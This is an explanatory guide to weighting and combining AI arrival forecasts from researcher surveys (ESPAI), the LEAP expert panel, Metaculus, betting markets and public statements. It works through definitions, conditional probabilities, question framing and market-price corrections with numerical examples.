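# How to weight and combine surveys, markets and expert statements about when advanced AI will arrive

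## What evidence is there about when advanced AI will arrive?

An AI timeline forecast is a prediction of when artificial intelligence will reach a defined level of ability, usually the ability to do most or all of the work that people now do. AI researchers, experienced forecasters, traders and the heads of AI companies all make such forecasts. Their dates differ by decades, partly because they disagree about how fast the technology will advance and partly because they have different events in mind. Anyone who quotes "the expert view" has combined some of these forecasts and left others out, perhaps without noticing.

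### Curves, 50% years and averages

A full forecast of this kind is a cumulative distribution function (CDF), a curve that gives the probability that the event has happened by each year. It starts near zero and never falls. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The combined curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

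The 50% year is the year in which the curve crosses one half, and it is the number headlines usually report. A 50% year of 2047 means that the respondents, taken together, thought arrival by 2047 about as likely as arrival later or never, not that they predicted arrival in 2047. The same respondents gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2027, only about three years after they answered, which the 50% year alone doesn't show.

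A pooled estimate is the single figure or curve produced by combining several sources, and a weight is each source's share of influence on it. Suppose two surveys include the same question. In survey A, 100 people answer, and their 50% years average 2040. In survey B, 25 people answer, and the average is 2060. With equal weights, the pooled estimate is 2050. Headcount weighting, which weights each source in proportion to its number of respondents, gives A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2, so the pooled estimate is 0.8 × 2040 + 0.2 × 2060 = 2044.

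The standard error measures how far a survey's average is likely to be from the population's true average because only some of the population answered. For a random sample, it equals the spread of the answers (their standard deviation) divided by the square root of the number of respondents. If answers in both surveys have a standard deviation of 20 years, the standard error is 20/√100 = 2 years for A and 20/√25 = 4 years for B, so having four times as many respondents halves the standard error.

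A small standard error means that the organisers have measured a group's average opinion precisely. The group can still be wrong about AI, and its members can still disagree widely. Grace and colleagues note on one of their graphs that the uncertainty band around the 2023 average is narrower than the 2022 one because more people answered, not because respondents' forecasts had converged.

### Who makes the forecasts

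People's judgments about AI timelines come from five main kinds of source: researcher surveys, standing expert panels, forecasting platforms, betting markets and individual public statements. (Some analysts also build models that project from trends in computing power and investment. Those models presumably enter the five sources too, through the people who have read them.)

The best-known researcher survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 wave, the organisers invited everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. They contacted about 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, the response rate was 15%. The organisers paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders.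 The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk would have no special reason to reply.

The 15% response rate is respectable for a survey of this type. AI Impacts compares it with the 4% that O'Donovan and colleagues got in a similar survey in 2025, and with an older analysis in which the median across 199 surveys was 26% but mailings to more than 20,000 people could expect around 10%. Still, about 85% of the people contacted did not reply, and their views could differ. The organisers looked up what they could about the non-respondents and found that women took part at about two thirds of the average rate, and researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia at 84% of it. The researchers in the Asian group who did answer expected human-level machines 11 years earlier than other respondents. On that evidence, a representative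 sample would have given a somewhat earlier date.

No respondent saw all the questions. To keep the survey short, the organisers assigned most questions to random subsets, which still represent the whole sample but are smaller than the headline number. Two of the questions matter most here:

- 1,714 people answered about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% year was 2047.
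- 774 people answered about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% year was 2116.

Both questions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. For HLMI, respondents were also asked to assume that science continues without major disruption. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed future years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The gap of almost 70 years between the forecasts for two such similar events surprised them, and they suspect that the wording of the questions explains at least some of it.

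The 2023 figures appear to be the latest. AI Impacts announced the 2024 results as "coming soon", but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an early 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, still treated the 2023 wave as the most recent large expert survey.

Other surveys cover a much narrower group. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* collected answers in February 2026 from 59 people who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival. It concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a label for broadly human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues describe eight definitions of AGI in use, but here it meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical jobs. The median year by which respondents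 gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036.

Readers of the published results objected to how the summit chose its attendees. One argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of views, and had then given them memos from that cluster to read. An organiser conceded some of this but thought many attendees had answered before reading much. Another commenter argued that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to build a career on its dangers, so few of them would attend such a meeting. This objection seems the more serious one for timelines.

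A standing panel differs from a survey in that it questions the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute has run one, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute invited experts using criteria it devised, such as citation counts, top-rated conference papers, work on the largest AI models or a post at a leading policy institute, and let those experts recommend others. This produced a group of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public.

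Roughly every month, panellists get five or six questions with background data and write down their reasons for their answers. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and the organisers also reward accuracy on questions that resolve soon enough to score. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, while ESPAI takes about 15 minutes.

LEAP has its own selection problem. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of the invited experts but 28% of those who answered. Staff of the top AI labs fell from 18% of invitations to 8% of answers. Murphy and colleagues weighted the panel's answers so that each group counted roughly in proportion to its share of the invitations, and found that the results barely changed.

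The panel forecast the arrival of AGI in its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

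The "if it does" condition matters when the figures go into a table, because the experts' 2050 date leaves out the 20% probability they put on AGI arriving after 2100 or never. The overall probability reaches one half when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%, which a straight line between the published points puts at about 2057. This conversion is rough because it joins the medians of separate answers, but it moves the date about seven years later.

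Forecasting platforms don't recruit their participants, and Metaculus, the most quoted, is open to anyone. According to the technology news site The Decoder, participants can revise their forecasts whenever they like, and the platform scores the forecasts and combines them into a community forecast. The question usually cited as the Metaculus AGI date is Anthony (2020), *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It requires a single system to meet four conditions, one of which is to pass as human in a two-hour conversation, with images and audio, with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine. About 1,900 people have made forecasts on this question. In mid-2026 the median was November 2030, and the middle half of the probability ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The median for a weaker version of the event was September 2027.

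Platform forecasts change quickly, so a figure is of little use without its date. The median on Anthony's question was around 2070 in 2020 and June 2033 in late October 2025. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also reported 2033 in February 2026, after a year in which the date had slipped by two years. By mid-2026 the median was more than two years earlier.

In a betting market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. The price also depends on things other than belief, such as how long traders are willing to tie up their stake. On Manifold, where people trade in a play currency called mana, the market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question and its criteria word for word. Trading was thin, at about 12,000 mana, and in 2025 the market implied an expected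 year of 2036. The expected year is a mean, and a few very late possibilities pull a mean well past the 50% year. The two crowds may therefore have agreed, even though the Manifold figure was three years later than the Metaculus figure of that autumn.

The last kind of evidence is individual public statements. These are not a sample of expert opinion, because speakers choose to make them and journalists choose whom to repeat. In Murphy and colleagues' summary, the leaders of the frontier AI companies predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than most of the study's panel. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital made "AGI 2027" the last of nine predictions in his *State of AI Report* in October 2026. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the prediction comes without a definition, so there is no clear way to score it. Benaich is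 unusual in scoring his own predictions every year. Of the ten in the previous edition, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

### The current figures

The table leaves out the individual statements, since most of them consist of a year with no probability attached.

| Source | When people answered | Number of people | Event | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | 1,714 of 2,778 | HLMI: every task | 2047 |
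| ESPAI, Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | 774 of 2,778 | FAOL: every occupation | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April to May 2026 | Panel of 339 (2025 count) | AGI: 90% of non-physical tasks | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April to May 2026 | Panel of 60 (2025 count) | AGI: 90% of non-physical tasks | 2047, if before 2100 |
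| Metaculus | Mid-2026 | About 1,900 | AGI: four tests | 2030 |
| Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised* | 2025 | Not given; 12,000 mana traded | Same four tests | 2036 (a mean) |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* | February 2026 | 59 | AGI: over 90% of roles | 2033 |

The years in the last column run from 2030 to 2116. The two extremes are forecasts of different events, so averaging them would be odd, but doing so shows how much the result depends on the weights. Equal weights give 2073. Weighting by headcount gives 2055 if the ESPAI figure counts for the 774 people who answered the FAOL question, and 2081 if it counts for all 2,778 who took the survey.

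## Are the sources forecasting the same event?

The sources mostly forecast different events, and no choice of weights can fix that. Averaging the dates of two different events doesn't produce a forecast of either. If an analyst gives Metaculus more weight than ESPAI, the pooled date moves earlier, partly because the Metaculus crowd has newer information and partly because AI could pass Metaculus's four tests more easily than it could do every occupation in the economy. The pooled date doesn't show how much each reason contributed.

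The analyst first has to pick one event and one date of assessment, then restate every source's forecast as the overall probability of that event as of that date. This can require adjusting for the event's definition, the question's format, any condition attached to the forecast, and the forecast's age. Adjusting for conditions is mostly arithmetic, but adjusting for definitions is harder, and some differences between definitions may have no good adjustment.

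### Tasks and occupations

ESPAI offers the cleanest evidence on definitions, because its organisers put two of them to randomly chosen parts of the same group of researchers. The type of person who answered therefore can't explain the difference in dates. Grace and colleagues give these results for the first three waves:

| Wave | 10% year, all tasks (HLMI) | 50% year, all tasks (HLMI) | 10% year, all occupations (FAOL) | 50% year, all occupations (FAOL) |
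|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

In every wave, the 50% year for all occupations is more than sixty years later than the 50% year for all tasks. On a plain reading it should be no later, because an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 wave, Mowshowitz asks whether respondents really expect machines to outdo people at everything, including AI research, and then go unused for generations.

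One explanation is a framing effect, in which wording that ought to make no difference changes people's answers. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause of the gap, but they point to several differences between the two sets of questions. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone who has read one abstract sentence about tasks. Some respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions told them not to.

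The FAOL question also lacked the HLMI question's instruction to assume no major disruption to science, so researchers who expect a war or a collapse would give later dates for FAOL. A rough calculation shows that this can't be the main cause of the gap between the two forecasts. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, repeated the published analysis and found that the FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051, so it is a little under 20% in 2047, when HLMI is at 50%. For disruption alone to explain this gap, respondents would have to expect at least a 60% chance of a disruption that blocks automation, since 0.4 × 50% = 20%. That seems far too high.

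The other explanation is that respondents had two different events in mind. They may have read "tasks" as desk work and "occupations" as including physical work, or thought that a job involves more than its listed tasks. If so, 2047 and 2116 are sincere forecasts of different events, and the gap between them isn't a distortion.

A framing effect probably accounts for most of the gap, because the definitions are so close and the lead-up to the two questions was so different. But the data can't settle it, and the two explanations call for different treatment. If the wording produced the gap, both figures are flawed measurements of one opinion and should be merged. Adamczewski merges them, giving the two sets of answers equal weight, and gets a 50% year of 2073. He also takes the median of respondents' curves, where Grace and colleagues take the mean. He has only moderate confidence that merging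 is an improvement, and argues for it partly because readers tend to take whichever figure suits them. Of the first 20 articles citing the survey that he looked at, six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither.

If respondents meant different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either one, and the analyst should use whichever question is closer to the target. Since nobody knows whether they did, it is safer to run the pool once with each figure and show both results. Shifting one curve by a fixed number of years won't convert it into the other, because the gap between them varies. In 2023 the curves were 10 years apart at the 10% point and 69 years apart at the 50% point. In Adamczewski's reproduction they reach 80% in 2110 and 2843.

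Definitions also get lost when figures are passed on. The questionnaire reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which comes from an earlier survey, uses the label HLMI for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That is much easier to achieve than ESPAI's HLMI. Sarma and colleagues attach the older definition to the ESPAI figures while describing the 69-year gap as a framing effect. Under that definition, a gap would be unsurprising, since "most professions" should come before "all occupations".

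If one event includes another, their forecasts can be checked against each other. A system that met the HLMI definition would come close to meeting LEAP's definition of AGI, which covers only non-physical tasks and only 90% of them. The chance of LEAP's AGI by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of HLMI. But the published 50% year is 2047 for HLMI and 2050 for LEAP's AGI. Correcting for the definitions would widen this gap, so something else must explain it, perhaps who answered, how the question was put, or the fact that LEAP's date is partly about its own panel.

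### When the event is a panel's verdict

LEAP asks its panelists to forecast the panel's own future verdict on AGI, because a forecast can be scored only if someone eventually decides whether the event has happened. The panel's first report, in November 2025, showed how easily this kind of question goes wrong.

That question described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. Panellists forecast what percentage of the panel would pick each scenario as the best match for actual progress. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard objected to this in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, comparing the answers to forecasts of vote share. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the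 vote may think the candidate is 70%, 80% or 90% likely to win.

In December 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal calculated how a panel's possible errors affect forecasts of its verdict. If an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and that the panel has a 90% chance of recognising it if it happens and a 20% chance of wrongly announcing it if it doesn't, the chance that the panel picks "rapid" is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. The same calculation works for shares of the panel, and it can be reversed to find the expert's own probability. An expert who forecasts that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid", and who expects 90% to choose it in a rapid world and 20% in any other, gives rapid progress only a (0.23 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 4% chance. If the expert expected the panel never to err, the same forecast would imply a 23% chance.

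Few panellists probably did this calculation in the middle of a long survey. titotal suspects that many gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, and reports that one respondent, a superforecaster, said they had misread the question. So the 23% may be close to what experts believed after all, but there is no way to know.

The institute corrected the report, which now states the result as a forecast of what panellists will say. It defended the design by arguing that such questions can be scored. One of the report's authors argued that its main findings rest on other evidence, and titotal accepts this. titotal proposes asking people directly for their probability and adding a separate question that can be scored.

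Bouchard also objected to the framing. Even in the slow scenario, AI handles roughly half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person about eight hours, and panellists had no lower option, which could have made fast progress look normal. One of the authors replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already been reached.

The 2026 AGI question avoids the vote-share mistake because panellists gave the probability that a majority will agree. Their answers still depend on how long the panel takes to recognise AGI and on the chance that it judges wrongly. The ESPAI questions are about what is feasible, so LEAP's dates should be somewhat later even where the two groups have the same expectations, though no published figure shows by how much.

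### Years or probabilities

A random half of the ESPAI respondents gave years for fixed probabilities and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years, so the two formats should have produced the same curve. Instead, the 50% point for HLMI was 2040 with fixed probabilities and 2057 with fixed years. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 waves, a shift that attracted much more attention.

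Adamczewski's tables of raw answers show the conflict without any curve-fitting. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answer for when the chance would reach 50% was 20 years away. In the fixed-years format, the median answer was a 30% chance within 20 years and 50% within 40. The pattern recurs in other questions. For the job of retail salesperson, the median answer in the fixed-years format was a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of respondents in the fixed-probabilities format put the 50% chance in 2043 or earlier.

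Format can matter far more than this. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute that Bouchard cites, the median estimated chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of events such as being struck by lightning.

Grace and colleagues do not know which question format gives more accurate forecasts of HLMI, so they weight the two equally, and the combined curve reaches 50% after 24 years, in 2047. This is reasonable as long as nobody has grounds for preferring one format, but the other sources don't blend formats this way. The AI safety leaders in the February 2026 survey named the year by which they saw a 50% chance, and LEAP's panellists seem to have answered in years too. The ESPAI figure for that format is 2040. Using it shrinks the gap between the safety leaders'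 2033 and the ESPAI researchers from 14 years to 7, so half of the apparent disagreement between the two groups may come from how the organisers asked the question. It also widens the gap between ESPAI and LEAP's 2050 from 3 years to 10.

### Disagreement between people and uncertainty about the event

Half of the safety leaders' answers fell between 2031 and 2036. On Metaculus, the middle half of the probability runs from March 2028 to October 2036. These similar-looking ranges measure different things. The Metaculus crowd gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving between those two dates. The safety leaders' range shows how much they disagree about the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. If all 59 had answered 2033, their range would have had zero width, even if each of them thought that AGI might come in 2028 or in 2070.

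A set of 50% years limits the average probability only loosely. About three quarters of the safety leaders gave a 50% year of 2036 or earlier. Each of them must give AGI at least a 50% chance by 2036, and each of the others at most 50%. The group's average probability of AGI by 2036 is therefore between 0.75 × 50% = 37.5% and 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 50% = 87.5%. Taking the average to be 75%, because three quarters of the 50% years fall by 2036, is a guess. To narrow the range, an analyst needs more points on each person's probability curve, or an assumption about how wide a typical person's curve is.

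Readers can also mistake a precise-looking average for agreement. Adamczewski's merged curve gives a 20% chance that all tasks or occupations can be automated by 2048, but the middle half of the respondents ranged from 1% to 60%. He recommends showing this range next to the curve instead of the usual sampling band around the average. LEAP's quartile years, 2039 and 2065, are the typical expert's own range for the event, so they show little about how far experts disagree.

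### Forecasts with an "if" attached

LEAP's 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 removes the assumption along the whole curve:

| Year | Probability of AGI by then, if it comes before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

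The overall curve reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional probability is 62.5%. The conversion also changes the comparison with ESPAI, where the probability of HLMI reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. LEAP's curve reaches 20% eight years later than ESPAI's and 50% about ten years later, but it reaches 80% ten years earlier. Whether LEAP's experts are the more cautious group therefore depends on the part of the curve being compared.

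The conversion is rough because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. For example, three panellists might give AGI a 95%, 80% and 40% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 90%, 30% and 62.5% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2057. The medians are 80% and 62.5%, which multiply to 50%. But the panellists' overall probabilities of AGI by 2057 are 85.5%, 24% and 25%, with a median of 25%. Multiplying the medians is exact when the panellists rank in the same order on both questions. That may be roughly true here, since people who are sure of AGI this century probably also expect it sooner. The institute could get the exact figure by multiplying each panellist's two answers before taking the median.

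ESPAI's HLMI forecast is also conditional, because it assumes no major disruption to science. The survey didn't ask respondents how likely a disruption was, so an analyst can only try out values. If the chance is 10% and a disruption would rule out HLMI altogether, the overall probability reaches 50% when the published forecast reaches 0.5/0.9 = 55.6%. The published curve rises from 50% in 2047 to 80% in 2110 and flattens as it rises, so a straight line between those points gives the latest possible date for reaching 55.6%, about 2059.

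Answers of "never" need the same care. Some ESPAI respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" where the form required a number of years. Grace and colleagues entered 100,000,000 years for them and found that the exact value didn't affect the result, because they average probabilities. A person who thinks the event will never happen adds roughly zero to the average probability for every year, just as LEAP's remaining 20% does. If they averaged years instead, a few such answers would dominate the mean. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answer for the 50% point of FAOL was 70 years and the mean was 784,000, which is about what one gets if fewer than one respondent in a hundred wrote "never".

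Dropping respondents who say the event will never happen is also a mistake, and harder to notice. If nine respondents give an event a 55% chance by 2050 and the tenth respondent says it will never happen, the average is 49.5%. Without the tenth respondent the average is 55%, but it is now a forecast of when the event will happen if it happens at all.

### Old forecasts

The ESPAI respondents answered in October 2023 and gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. It has not arrived. That much can be built into the forecast. If F(t) is the original probability of arrival by year t, the probability given that nothing has happened by year s is

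F(t | not by s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

The numerator is the probability the forecast gave to arrival between s and t, and the denominator rescales it because arrival before s has been ruled out. With s = 2027, the chance of HLMI by 2031 falls from 20% to (0.20 − 0.10)/0.90 = 11%, and the chance by 2047 falls from 50% to (0.50 − 0.10)/0.90 = 44%. The new 50% year is when the old curve reaches 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 55%, which is after 2047 and, by the straight-line limit, no later than 2057.

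Applying the formula to an average of many people's curves also changes how much each person counts. Someone who gave a 20% chance of arrival by 2027 then has 0.8 times the influence of someone who gave 0%, because the second person's forecast has been more accurate so far.

The formula uses only the fact that HLMI hasn't happened yet, which can only push the date later. It leaves out everything else respondents would have learned since, such as how capable AI systems have become. That omission can matter a lot. Updating ESPAI's 2022 curve by formula a year later would have moved its 50% year slightly past 2060, but the researchers who answered in 2023 moved it to 2047.

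Most of the news since then also suggests that advanced AI will arrive earlier. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 wave with "sooner than we thought" in the title, though the summary on its home page gives no dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers LEAP's survey of late 2025, reports that AI benchmark scores had exceeded most panellists' near-term expectations. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that AI experts, superforecasters and the public had all expected slower progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that many forecasters revised their timelines again after a November 2026 report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems.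 An old forecast that an analyst has updated only by formula has therefore probably moved in the wrong direction.

Shifting the ESPAI date by however much the Metaculus median has moved since 2023 would make it partly a copy of the Metaculus forecast, which would then count twice in the pool. People also react to news differently. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and level 8 a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But 15% of participants had gone up by more than one level and 11% had come down by more than one. We can't work out from the 2023 researchers'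 old answers how they would answer today, so ESPAI's 2047 date should be labelled as an opinion from 2023 when it is pooled.

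## How can a market price or a public statement be turned into a usable forecast?

A market contract has a price and a deadline, and an interview often yields only a phrase like "two to three years", so neither gives a cumulative distribution function (CDF) for the arrival date. Before pooling either with the surveys, an analyst has to work out which event it concerns and what probability it implies.

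### From prices to a curve

On the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket, people bet real money on events by buying Yes or No contracts. A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens by the deadline, and a No contract pays $1 if it doesn't. If Yes costs 44 cents, a buyer breaks even on average when the event has a 44% chance, so the price gives roughly one point on the cumulative distribution function (CDF) for when the event will happen.

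Contracts on the same event with different deadlines give more points. These were the prices in April 2026 of Kalshi's contracts on OpenAI announcing that it has attained AGI, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*:

| Deadline | Price of Yes | Probability added since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 15% | 15% |
| End of 2027 | 26% | 11% |
| End of 2029 | 44% | 18% |

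The other 56% covers every later year and "never", so this curve has no 50% year unless the analyst extends it. If no announcement comes in 2026, the prices imply a 13% chance (11/85) of one in 2027, and about the same each year for 2028 and 2029. At that rate the curve would cross 50% in late 2030, but this date depends on the analyst's assumption that the rate continues, since none of these contracts runs past 2029.

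The price of a contract on whether something will happen by a deadline should also fall as the deadline approaches, because there is less time left for it to happen. Kalshi's price for OpenAI announcing by the end of 2026 that it has achieved AGI was 15% in April. Polymarket's was 12% in early June, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, and 9% in August, according to Dilmegani's running list of forecasts, *AGI/Singularity*. If 15% was right with eight and a half months left, and the chance per month stayed constant, the price should have been 12% in early June and 8% in mid-August. The actual prices were close to these, so traders had barely changed their minds.

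Kalshi's contract for the end of 2029 rose from 44% in April to 45% in August. Updating the April curve for four months without an announcement, using the formula for old forecasts, gives about 40%, so traders had become slightly more confident. Both August prices come from Dilmegani's list, which may lag behind the markets. It gives 2033 as the Metaculus date for August, although Metaculus had already shown 2030 in mid-2026.

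### The cost of waiting

A trader who buys a contract that settles in 2029 usually can't spend that money until then, unless they sell the contract first. Suppose it is April 2026, a savings account pays 4% a year, and everyone agrees that some event has a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2029. A contract that pays $1 if the event happens trades at 20 cents. A trader could bet against the event by buying No for 80 cents, which would pay 90 cents on average. That is a gain of 12.5%, but over 3.7 years it comes to only 3.2% a year. The savings account pays more and carries no risk, so nobody corrects the price. An analyst who reads the price as a probability then reports 20%, when every trader believes 10%.

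More generally, let q be the price of Yes and d the value today of $1 paid at settlement. Buying Yes makes sense only if you think the probability is above q/d, and buying No only if you think it is below 1 − (1 − q)/d. At 4% annual interest over 3.7 years, d is 0.865, so anyone who puts the probability between 35% and 51% has no reason to trade the 44-cent contract. For the contract that settles at the end of 2026, the April price of 15 cents gives a range of only 13% to 15%.

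Some exchanges pay interest on open positions, which narrows the range. The range is wider if traders expect to earn more than 4% elsewhere. Without better information, an analyst should enter the 2029 contract as a probability of 35% to 51%.

### Announcing AGI and having it

Kalshi's contract covers only OpenAI, so its 44% is a lower bound on the probability that any company announces AGI by the end of 2029. Suppose there is a 30% chance that at least one other company does so. If that chance were independent of OpenAI's, the probability of at least one announcement would be 1 − 0.56 × 0.70 = 61%. If OpenAI were certain to announce whenever a rival did, it would be 44%. The companies use similar methods and face similar obstacles, so the probability is probably between those two figures.

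That bound applies only to announcements. OpenAI could announce AGI without having built it, or build it and say nothing. The arithmetic is the same as for LEAP's forecasts of its own verdict. Suppose a trader thinks OpenAI would announce with 90% probability if it had AGI by the deadline, and with 30% probability if it didn't. A price of 44% then implies a (0.44 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 23% chance that OpenAI will have AGI. If the 30% were 10%, the same price would imply 42.5%. Both results are below 44%, so the price isn't a lower bound even on the probability that OpenAI will have AGI.

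On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that OpenAI says the model "likely marks the onset" of AGI. Constantin (2026) went further in the headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

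Kalshi's rule for deciding whether OpenAI has announced that it achieved AGI relies on OpenAI's own word. Polymarket's contract pays if OpenAI or an official representative announces that the company has created AGI, but Polymarket also considers "a consensus of credible reporting". Brockman, as OpenAI's president, is presumably an official representative, but it is unclear whether his remarks count as such an announcement. ClearMarket, which grades settlement rules, had given the Polymarket contract a C in June because several sources can decide the outcome and no rule covers a conflict between them. Two traders could therefore agree completely about what Astra can do and still disagree about what the contract is worth.

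Traders have argued over such clauses on Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at or claim to have AGI by 2025 end?*. One said OpenAI had already hinted at having AGI, and another replied that a hint shouldn't count if executives were dropping it to get out of a contract. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that traders lose well-judged bets on the small print often enough to have a slang word for the victim.

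An analyst forecasting when AI will reach a given level of ability should probably keep the OpenAI contracts out of the main pool, because the correction for false announcements is a guess that can halve the estimate.

### Thin markets and headcounts

Markets correct errors when someone can make money by doing so. According to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, 504 traders had made 3,371 transactions in the Polymarket contract by June 2026, averaging about $23 per transaction and totaling $78,000. Offers worth $9,139 were open. If a trader had known that the true probability was 8% when the price was 12%, spending the whole $9,139 on No at 88 cents would have earned about $400 on average. The actual profit would have been smaller because buying that much would have moved the price, so few experts would have done the research needed to find the error.

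Volumes like this are typical. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* counts 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks such as wars and bank failures, with a median volume of $82,000. The mean is over $1.3 million, so a few popular markets attract most of the money. Questions that settle soon are often among these popular markets. Drew, in *When Will We Reach AGI*, reports that bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in one week.

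On Manifold, traders can't earn cash by correcting a wrong price, though they can earn mana and a reputation. As of August 2026, more than 1,100 Manifold users had put the first AI to pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test at 2034, according to Dilmegani. On Metaculus, 180 people had put a very similar event at 2029. The tests may differ in detail, and one date may be a mean and the other a median, but five years is a wide gap. The size of the crowds doesn't show which date is right.

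A market should enter the pool as one source with one curve, however many people traded in it. A survey collects one answer from each respondent, so the organisers can measure how much the answers vary. A market price is already an aggregate, and someone who stakes $5,000 can move it more than a hundred people who stake $5 each. Many of the 504 Polymarket traders may also have sold their contracts long ago. Nobody knows what probability each of them had in mind, so there is no standard deviation to divide by √504. Dilmegani nevertheless counts 3,900 "predictions" from Manifold, Kalshi and Metaculus towards a total of 10,000. In a pool weighted by headcount, a website would gain weight simply by being popular. The analyst should instead judge a market's likely error from its definition, settlement date and trading volume.

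### Recording what individuals say

Public statements take more interpretation than prices. Four rules prevent most of the avoidable errors:

- Enter each person once, however often journalists quote them.
- Use the person's latest statement, and record its date.
- Record the definition of AGI that the speaker was using.
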